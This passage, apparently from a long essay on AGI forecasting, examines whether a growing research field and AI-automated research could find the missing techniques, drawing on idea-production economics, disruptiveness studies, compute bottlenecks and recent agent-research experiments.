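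In November 2025 Google researchers proposed Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly, so that new information does not immediately overwrite old knowledge. Their test architecture, Hope, predicted text and found facts in long documents better than comparable transformers. However, the models had around a billion weights, and Hope's advantage could shrink in larger ones. An architecture's advantage can change with scale; the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew.

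## Whether more researchers and papers bring more new techniques

The laboratories working on JEPA, continual learning and other alternatives are a small part of a very large field. The argument from the size of the field is that research effort across the whole field is large and growing (premise 1), and that more effort brings more unforeseen techniques (premise 2). Premise 1 is true by every available measure, but the rate of growth differs widely from one measure to another, and progress over decades depends on that rate.

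### How large the field is

Stanford University's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, an increase of about 9 percent a year. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 3,240 papers in 2017 and 21,575 in 2025, an increase of about 27 percent a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that OpenAI's staff has grown even faster, about 2.3-fold a year.

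In a publication count, a hospital team's paper on training an existing network on its own scans counts as much as the paper that introduced the transformer. Submission counts include repeats, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another conference. Chatbots have also made papers quicker to write, which may explain some of the recent growth. Staff numbers include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

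Nobody has a good count of AI researchers. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published in leading venues to its survey, which gives a rough size for the active core. That list leaves out people who publish elsewhere and company employees who don't publish at all. The second omission is serious because leading companies now keep more of their methods secret than they did a decade ago. Counts of papers miss these secret methods, and researchers elsewhere cannot build on them, so the same number of researchers may produce less progress in closed laboratories than if they published.

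### The inputs argument

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued in a 2023 interview that the chance of AGI in any given year is unusually high. Nobody knows how much input AGI requires, but he said that computation for machine learning had been growing four times as fast as in most of the history of AI, so a year of growth was more likely than before to reach the required amount.

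As a hypothetical example, suppose the required amount of computation is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude. If computation grows fourfold a year, it covers 0.6 orders of magnitude each year, so the chance of reaching the requirement this year is 6 percent. If it covered a quarter of that, 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, the chance would be 1.5 percent.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen replies that the argument is valid only if every necessary input is growing. He thinks AGI also requires original thinkers working on the nature of intelligence, whom he calls "great natural philosophers", and that this input is "only being somewhat scaled up". Many new researchers think alike, and many of them enlarge, apply or vary existing ideas. He adds that extra people barely speed up insights that have to come one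 after another.

This reply is plausible but hard to test, because nobody counts original thinkers. If they were a fixed share of all researchers, their number would have grown with the field, so Benson-Tilsen's reply holds only if their share has fallen. It may well have, since a field with high salaries and established methods attracts people who want to use those methods, but those salaries also draw gifted people out of physics and mathematics. Benson-Tilsen still thinks numbers matter, and writes that if he built a formal forecast, he would adjust it for how many people do original AI research over time.

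### The idea production function

Economists describe the link between researchers and progress with a formula called the idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the efficiency of AI training. R is research input. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help at a given moment, and it falls below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances and the easy ideas run out. If β is zero, past discoveries don't affect the difficulty of the next percentage gain.

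If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, because the square root of 4 is 2. The doubling doesn't last, because faster progress raises A, and a higher A makes the next percentage gain harder.

For A to keep growing at a constant rate, R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. The growth rate of R^λ is λ times that of R, and the growth rate of A^β is β times that of A. Setting them equal gives

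growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers but not the number itself. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, a field that expands by 20 percent a year improves its technology by 10 percent a year. If expansion slows to 4 percent, progress eventually slows to 2 percent, even though the field is larger than ever. If the field stops expanding altogether, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 10 percent a year to 5 percent after ten years and about 3 percent after twenty.

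By this formula, progress keeps slowing once a field stops growing, even if the field is large. Premise 4, that a few decades is long enough, therefore depends on whether research input keeps growing for decades, not just on the size of the field, which defenders of the argument often cite.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so a less talented researcher, who earns less, counts for less.

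Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held from 1971 to 2014, but the number of researchers it required rose 18-fold. A longer working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives these results for other fields:

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Estimate of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
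| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Listed firms, by sales | 3 decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Cotton is an exception to the decline. In some areas of cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a new area may get easier before it gets harder.

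Chips have the lowest positive β in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the whole economy. Productivity fell because research on chips expanded so quickly and improved them so much. Each 1 percent improvement in chips made the next percentage gain only about 0.2 percent harder.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the measure itself. After 25 doublings, a chip had about 32 million times as many transistors as it started with, so it is hardly surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than going from one to two. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

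The objection matters for AI because a missing idea is a single discovery, not a percentage gain. If λ is 1, the absolute amount that each researcher adds to A is proportional to A^(1−β). As technology advances, that amount rises if β is below 1, as with chips, and falls if β is above 1, as in the whole economy. Ideas about chips therefore became harder to find only if an idea must bring a fixed percentage gain.

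### What the function predicts for AI

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into the return to research, r = λ/β, the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimated r at 0.825 for the Stockfish chess program, so doubling research effort made the program about 1.8 times better on the measure used. Its 90 percent intervals for r were 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.5 to 3.7 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites later work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

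If λ is 1, r is 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the US economy, based on figures from Bloom and colleagues. Easy gains seem to run out faster in AI research than in chip research, but much more slowly than in the economy as a whole.

All these estimates are shaky. Authors' names on papers are a weak proxy for research effort. Progress can also increase effort, because a rapidly advancing field attracts researchers, and this makes researchers look more productive than they are. For this reason, *Estimating Idea Production* describes as weak its evidence that effort drives progress in computer chess.

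Taken at face value, an r between 1.2 and 1.9 means research input would have to grow 1.8- to 2.5-fold every year to sustain a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. OpenAI's staff has grown at about that rate, but a company of 5,000 people that grew 2.3-fold a year would employ more than 20 million after ten years. If research input grew by 10 percent a year instead, efficiency would eventually improve by 12 to 20 percent a year. The present pace is therefore a poor guide to the next thirty years, unless the growth in research input comes from something other than human researchers, such as computation for experiments or AI systems that do research.

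In these estimates, A measures performance or efficiency. A forecaster can use the function to work out how much cheaper it will be to train a model of today's kind, but not to predict when researchers might find a method that lets a model learn on the job. Counting the new ideas themselves would be a better guide to premise 2, and some researchers have tried to do this by studying scientific papers.

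### Do large fields bury new ideas?

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that a very large number of new papers can slow a field's progress. Readers who cannot keep up judge each new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors present their work as an extension of well-known work. New ideas also compete for attention, and none gets enough to change the field.

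They measured whether later papers cite a new paper without the earlier work it built on, which would suggest that the new paper disrupted that work, or cite both together, which would suggest that it developed that work. The table shows how their estimates change with the number of papers a field publishes each year. "Highly disruptive" means in the top 5 percent of scores, and the last column multiplies the size of the field by the share of its papers that are highly disruptive.

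| Papers a year | Disruptive | Highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of highly disruptive papers, in the last column, is more relevant to whether anyone finds a missing idea than the falling shares that critics of the argument from numbers usually quote. That number rises about sevenfold when the total number of papers rises a hundredfold, as it would if λ were about 0.4. Most of the gain comes early, and the tenfold increase from 10,000 to 100,000 papers raises the number by only two thirds.

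Famous papers also become harder to displace as a field grows. The correlation between one year's list of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. A large field might therefore contain a disruptive idea that no one builds on.

These are correlations, and Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes. Fields usually grow as they age, for instance, although Chu and Evans still found an effect of size after accounting for time. Their findings cover artificial intelligence, which is one of the ten largest subjects they plot, but AI may escape part of the problem. A blog post about their paper, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), suggests that tools a small laboratory can easily check still spread fast, and gives deep learning as an example. Someone who doubts a new training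 method can try it within days, whatever its inventor's reputation. Ideas that no quick test can confirm, such as a new account of how concepts form, benefit less from this.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, studied change over time instead of field size. They used 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. For each work they looked at later ones published within five years. Let a be the number that cite the work but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. The work's score, called the CD index, is

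CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

If 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite only its references and 20 cite both, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means the work completely replaced what came before, and −1 means it only reinforced earlier work. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad area of science.

According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while their share fell. If that were true of AI, it would weaken premise 2, since many times more research would have produced no more radical ideas. It would weaken the argument's conclusion less, because a constant supply of radical ideas might still include the missing one within a few decades.

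The decline may be partly an error in the data. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a work with no recorded references has b and c equal to zero, so it scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 scores of 1 among the papers. When the researchers removed the scores of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then sampled works that scored 1 and had no recorded references, and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did contain references. Old databases had failed to record them, and average scores fell as records improved.

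Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains without these works. When they removed papers without references from their critics' own data, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied their critics' statistical correction, the average score of papers fell by 0.082, nearly the difference between an ordinary paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. They also found that about a fifth of the critics' sample consisted of items that are not research and normally have no references, such as editorials, book reviews and the children's book *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*.

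Faulty records probably inflated the original decline, though a smaller decline is probably real. Its relevance to AI is doubtful either way. The papers studied end in 2010, before deep learning took off, and Park and colleagues cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. That finding fits both the transformer's success over recurrent networks and the idea that fields are most open to disruption while young. If that idea is right, AI's disruptiveness may fall as the field ages.

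### Steps that must follow one another

Some discoveries are possible only after others. Nobody could have trained a reasoning model like o1 without a large pretrained model to start from, and such pretrained models depended on the transformer.

Suppose AGI needs four more ideas in sequence, and each takes five years to find, then three years to build, test and teach to the rest of the field. The total is 32 years. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers halves the search time but leaves the other three years per idea unchanged, so the total falls only to 22 years. Even with unlimited researchers, it would be 12 years.

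Recent steps in deep learning came two or three years apart: attention in 2014, the transformer in 2017, GPT-3 in 2020, chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 and o1 in 2024. The pace stayed about the same although submissions to NeurIPS grew nearly sevenfold between 2017 and 2025. At that pace, thirty years would allow roughly twelve more steps. However, the list includes only steps that succeeded, and a single step can take decades, as backpropagation did.

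Benson-Tilsen expects "sequential bottlenecks between many insights". If he is right about how many insights are missing, having more researchers would help only modestly. If only one or two are missing, or if researchers can look for them in parallel, these bottlenecks would hardly matter over a few decades.

### Crowding into the same ideas

Extra researchers also help less if they try what others are already trying. If 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 possible research directions at random, some directions get several people and others get none, so the researchers cover only about 632 directions. Quadrupling the number of researchers to 4,000 raises that to about 982, an increase of only 55 percent.

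Researchers don't choose directions at random. Suppose 90 percent of them choose among the 100 most fashionable directions. Then 1,000 researchers cover only about 195 directions. If the field grows to 4,000 researchers and a tenth of them still choose other directions, the total more than doubles, to about 423. But if every newcomer chooses a fashionable direction, the total stays at about 195.

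Crowding is therefore compatible with premise 2 as long as some of the new people and money go to unfashionable ideas. The billion dollars that LeCun raised for AMI Labs is evidence that some of the money does. But citations, jobs and access to computation go mostly to researchers who work on language models, and the pattern that Chu and Evans found suggests that the incentive to work on popular ideas grows with the size of a field.

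Economists have not agreed on a value for λ, the parameter for this effect. Bloom and colleagues use 1 because wages already adjust for less talented recruits, and they check their results with 0.75, the value that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also adopts. They point out that λ may be lower in the short run. A field that doubles within a year duplicates more work than one that doubles over twenty, because newcomers have had less time to spread out across different problems. AI has grown unusually fast, so its short-run λ may be low now and could rise if growth slows.

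Some duplication is useful, because a second group may make an idea work after the first has failed.

### Computation for experiments

More researchers may not help if they have to share the same chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining techniques used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each technique, he added up the computation that the experiments in the original paper required.

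Developing these techniques often took little computation. The transformer's inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the techniques needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Barnett estimates that researchers limited to eight H100s, a type of chip common in AI data centres, could have developed about half of the 36 techniques.

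But among techniques that needed a significant amount of computation, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. Each year a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before, so the cost of these experiments roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues to 2028, the median technique will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Few university groups have that many, so fewer people could be able to make such discoveries even as the number of researchers grows.

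Barnett's figures are minimums for the computing power researchers used, because published papers leave out failed experiments and many ideas need further tests at larger scale. The figures also exclude techniques that companies keep secret and everything after pretraining. But researchers with fewer chips might have found ways to test the same ideas with less computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked more directly whether researchers can make up for a lack of computation. They combine research computation K and labour L into a single research effort F, which takes the place of R in the idea production function. With equal weights,

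F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, clever planning can largely make up for scarce experiments. If it is below 1, scarce computation caps what any number of researchers can achieve. The table shows how F changes when the number of researchers grows and computation stays fixed.

| σ | Effort with 4 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times the researchers |
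|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 2.58 | 2.3 times | 35 times |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computation became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. Companies that can easily replace people with chips should shift strongly towards chips as this happens. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

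They then assumed instead that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest model. Because models grew so fast, each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as computation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

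The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computation, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by definition. Their staff counts also include people who do no research.

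Barnett's list suggests that each version is right for some ideas. Researchers need only a few chips and careful thought to find a faster way to do the same calculation, but they need very large experiments to find a method whose advantage appears only in very large models. If the missing idea is of the first kind, more researchers help even when chips are scarce, but if it is of the second kind, finding it may depend on a few companies. In that case, slower growth of the largest models might even help, because the same research budget would buy more experiments at nearly full size.

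### What a large field makes likely

These bottlenecks are weakest for ideas that are close to current methods, easy to test and easy to recognise as improvements. A large field will very likely keep finding such ideas, including some evolutions of the recipe as well as tuning. Continual learning is less certain because, although many groups work on it, a convincing test might take months of use. The odds are hardest to judge for a new way of forming concepts, because few people are looking for one and nobody has a good test for it.

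Benson-Tilsen discusses a blunt version of the argument: so many people are trying to build AGI that one of them will succeed unless something makes it impossible. He calls this "kind of true" but says it only leads back to the question of how much conceptual progress those people will make. The number of researchers can raise or lower an estimate of that progress, but the estimate has to start from something else.

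If, for illustration, a field of the present size had a 2 percent chance each year of finding a particular missing idea, its chance over 25 years would be about 40 percent. If the field immediately grew tenfold and radical ideas became more common at the rate Chu and Evans found in the largest fields, the 25-year chance would be about 57 percent. It would be about 80 percent with λ at 0.5, and would stay at about 40 percent if the supply of radical ideas did not grow. If the yearly chance started at 0.1 percent, even the most favourable of these assumptions would give only about 8 percent over 25 years.

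## Whether AI systems could find the missing techniques

These figures are based on the assumption that people do the research. If AI systems could do it too, a company could add researchers as fast as it could buy chips. This would strengthen premise 2, that more effort brings more unforeseen techniques, but how much depends on which parts of research the systems can do.

Much of AI research consists of running experiments, which means writing code, starting training runs and fixing whatever breaks. Researchers also improve known methods to score better on tests. Less often, they conceive a new approach, which includes choosing the question and recognising when an idea has failed. AI systems already run experiments well and often improve known methods, but there is little evidence so far that they can conceive new approaches and carry them through.

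### Running experiments

One test of this ability, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had reached the top of the benchmark.

AI companies now delegate a large amount of such work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That figure measures running time, including time spent on dead ends. More than half of the successful tasks that would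 take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities.

Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company measured this on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would also find the problem, decide how to address it and deploy the solution without human involvement. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude does that.

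Both companies measured their own work and sell the models in question. Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The rise since February is probably real because it is so large, but Claude may lead a quarter of the work without producing a quarter of the ideas.

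### Improving a known method against a score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, searches for better programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. The language model's proposals do not all have to work, because the evaluator filters out the failures.

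Other groups have applied the same idea to AI itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such projects. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code, with software that keeps the versions that do better on programming tests. The company Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly.

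A more detailed test concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and sharing their results.

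If a model originally scored b on a benchmark and scores s after training, the method has closed the fraction (s − b)/(1 − b) of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the fractions together, a method that left the score on any one benchmark unchanged scored zero overall.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, which exaggerates how good it is. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. Their result is better evidence that agents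 can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model use, than that agents have better ideas.

The agents mostly tried variations on published methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique, training the model on selected answers of its own. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another language model judged novel, the winning method's novelty score for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In a separate test of behaviour, the more novel method did worse on sycophancy but much better on a different failure, power seeking. Agents can evidently move away from familiar ideas when required to. But these were new ways of fine-tuning small models, which is far from a new way of learning, and a language model's rating is a weak measure of originality.

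### From small models to large ones

Improvements found this way matter more if they also work in the largest models. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found faster low-level code that cut the training time of Gemini models by about 1 percent. This change worked at full scale, but it sped up an existing calculation without changing how the models learn.

The search by Chen and colleagues used models with roughly two to seven billion weights, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. An early trial used a much stronger model, an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, for which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training examples. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a set of 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 percent. The score covers only the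 ten failures, and Sonnet 5 could change the training data but not the training method.

OpenAI has also said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped fine-tune a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page description of the models does not mention this. All these cases involve faster code, better data or routine training work. The stronger claim is that AI can find missing ideas. Evidence for it would be a new architecture or way of learning that an AI system proposed and that still helped after developers scaled it up.

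### Conceiving a new approach

To test whether AI can do complete research projects, some developers have sent AI-written papers to academic reviewers. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But acceptance is partly luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

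Kirgis and colleagues used a stricter test. They gave an agent based on Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so it could not find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training examples. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

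The agents completed the engineering without human help, apart from a repair to the software that ran them. They fixed broken servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing, but found a few minor results interesting.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents struggled when those ideas failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and then spent most of the remaining 110 hours arguing that no good method existed. Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human authors did, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished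 with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw many of the same failures, so the software the agents ran in was probably not the main cause. Before the experiments, most of the collaborators they surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, so even informed observers underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

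Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the original authors had worked on their questions for months. Kirgis and his core colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since the experiments. The results are still the most direct evidence on open-ended research, and they suggest that a lack of initial ideas is not the only obstacle, since a system will also discard good ideas if it cannot tell whether the idea or the test was at fault.

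### The feedback argument

If AI systems speed up AI research, the research produces better AI systems, which can speed it up further. In principle, this growth can be faster than exponential. For example, if A is the level of technology and dA/dt = k·A², A becomes infinite at time 1/(k·A₀), where A₀ is the starting level. Genewein and colleagues note that in natural, finite systems, frictions slow such growth long before that point.

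The loop accelerates if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the two in a single number, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an outbreak will grow. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement build up over successive generations of AI. According to the paper, AI can pass this threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and can also progress rapidly without reaching it. Fast progress alone is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

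Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, progress in AI keeps accelerating, without more staff or more chips, if

r · u · c > 1

Here r is the same return to research as in the idea production function. The second factor, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third, c, is a measure of how many points better algorithms add. Cunningham and his co-authors set r at 1 and c at 6.5. With that value of c, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then holds if u is above 1/6.5, meaning each extra point must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

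They estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

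The estimate is rough, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which the same calculation would convert to only 2 to 4 percent per point. Labour is also only one input to research, so making engineers faster raises total research effort by a smaller factor.

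Other uncertainties could mean that progress is closer to being self-sustaining. If r were between 1.2 and 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the threshold would fall to between 13 and 8 percent. At the lower end, a true fourfold gain would just be enough. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The available figures best support the conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining, but they cannot rule out a change within a few years.

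The argument from the size of the field depends on research input growing for decades, not on a self-sustaining loop. AI systems could supply that growth after the number of human researchers levels off. For finding the missing techniques, what the loop would improve matters more than whether it sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a benchmark, from the broad abilities that most economically valuable work requires. Progress in narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones lag behind. It could also come in spurts. Suppose training has two stages with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and their costs add up, so that overall efficiency A is given by

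1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two stages cost the same at first and AI can improve only one, cutting that stage's cost to almost nothing would still leave about half the total. Progress would then stall until somebody improved the other stage.

The missing techniques may depend on a part of research that AI does not speed up. Cunningham and his co-authors think it plausible that agents will steadily improve benchmark scores but remain worse at making breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. They also describe how a system might, while pursuing a better score, discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates a model's weights during use, which would remove two of the most often cited limits.

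### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The strongest evidence that AI can discover things unknown to people comes from mathematics. Besides the result on fluid flow and the large batch of manuscripts, Genewein and colleagues list a proposed proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. They also list candidate refutations, as yet unconfirmed, of the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the worst-case time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many computer scientists assume the hypothesis in their work, so a confirmed refutation would show that a model can reach a conclusion that its training text mostly contradicts.

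Such results show that models can sustain long arguments that nobody had written down, an ability that is directly useful for some AI research. The proofs about which problems a transformer can solve are mathematics, so an AI system could help find similar results for proposed architectures before anyone pays to train them.

But people had already stated the famous problems on this list and decided what would count as a solution. Proving stated conjectures is therefore weak evidence that a system can find the right question when nobody has posed it. Proofs are also easier to check. Lean can check a finished proof quickly and with near certainty, if someone has translated the problem correctly. Testing a new learning method requires training runs, which cost far more, give noisy results and may mislead if the models are small.

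It is also too early to say whether mathematicians will adopt any new concepts from these proofs. Work on old problems has sometimes produced such concepts. In the 1830s, Évariste Galois helped create group theory, now used throughout mathematics, while working out which equations can be solved by formulas built from roots.

### Can a limited system find what it lacks?

The case against automated research is that it may be circular. If finding the missing technique takes originality and current systems lack it, then a million copies of them would lack it too. Tests by Chen and colleagues give this some support, since nearly all the agents chose the same approach to sycophancy although they could have tried others.

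The argument fails if people supply the originality. Suppose people would take ten years to find and develop a missing idea, three of them spent thinking and seven building and testing. If AI made the building and testing ten times faster, the total would fall to 3.7 years. With seven years of thinking and three of building and testing, it would fall only to 7.3. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

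Discoveries also don't always require an original thinker. Evolution produced human intelligence by varying organisms and keeping what worked, without understanding anything. AlphaEvolve uses a similar process but makes much better guesses. But evolution needed an enormous number of trials, and each trial of a new way of learning may require an expensive training run. This kind of search is practical only if small, cheap tests can identify promising ideas.

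The transformer was a paradigm shift, but its inventors could test it easily by measuring the quality of its translations. An automated search could in principle have tried the same change, which was to replace the recurrence in recurrent networks with attention. This shows that a radical idea can sometimes be found by testing changes to existing designs. In hindsight, though, it is easy to underestimate the difficulty of picking this change out of a vast number of others.

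How much AI can help depends on whether people can measure progress on a given limit. Learning from less data is well suited to automated search, because agents can train small models on a fixed amount of text and compare their scores. Continual learning is harder because realistic tests are slow, but developers can still define success. For new concepts, people would have to judge the results, and an automated search could produce far more candidates than they could examine.

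Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. If most of the missing techniques can be found by improving such scores, AI systems with today's limits could help find them considerably sooner. If finding them depends on seeing a problem in a new way, AI would for now mainly save time for the people who do that.

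## Whether the missing techniques are within reach

People or AI systems will find the missing techniques within a few decades only if those techniques exist and are not too hard to find. There is strong evidence that AGI is possible. People often cite the same evidence for the separate claim that AGI will come soon.

### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible. It consists of ordinary matter and runs on about 20 watts. Over eighteen years that adds up to about 3,200 kilowatt-hours, which a single H100 chip running at its full 700 watts would use in about six months. The instructions for growing a brain are also fairly short. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits of information, so it would fit in less than a gigabyte.

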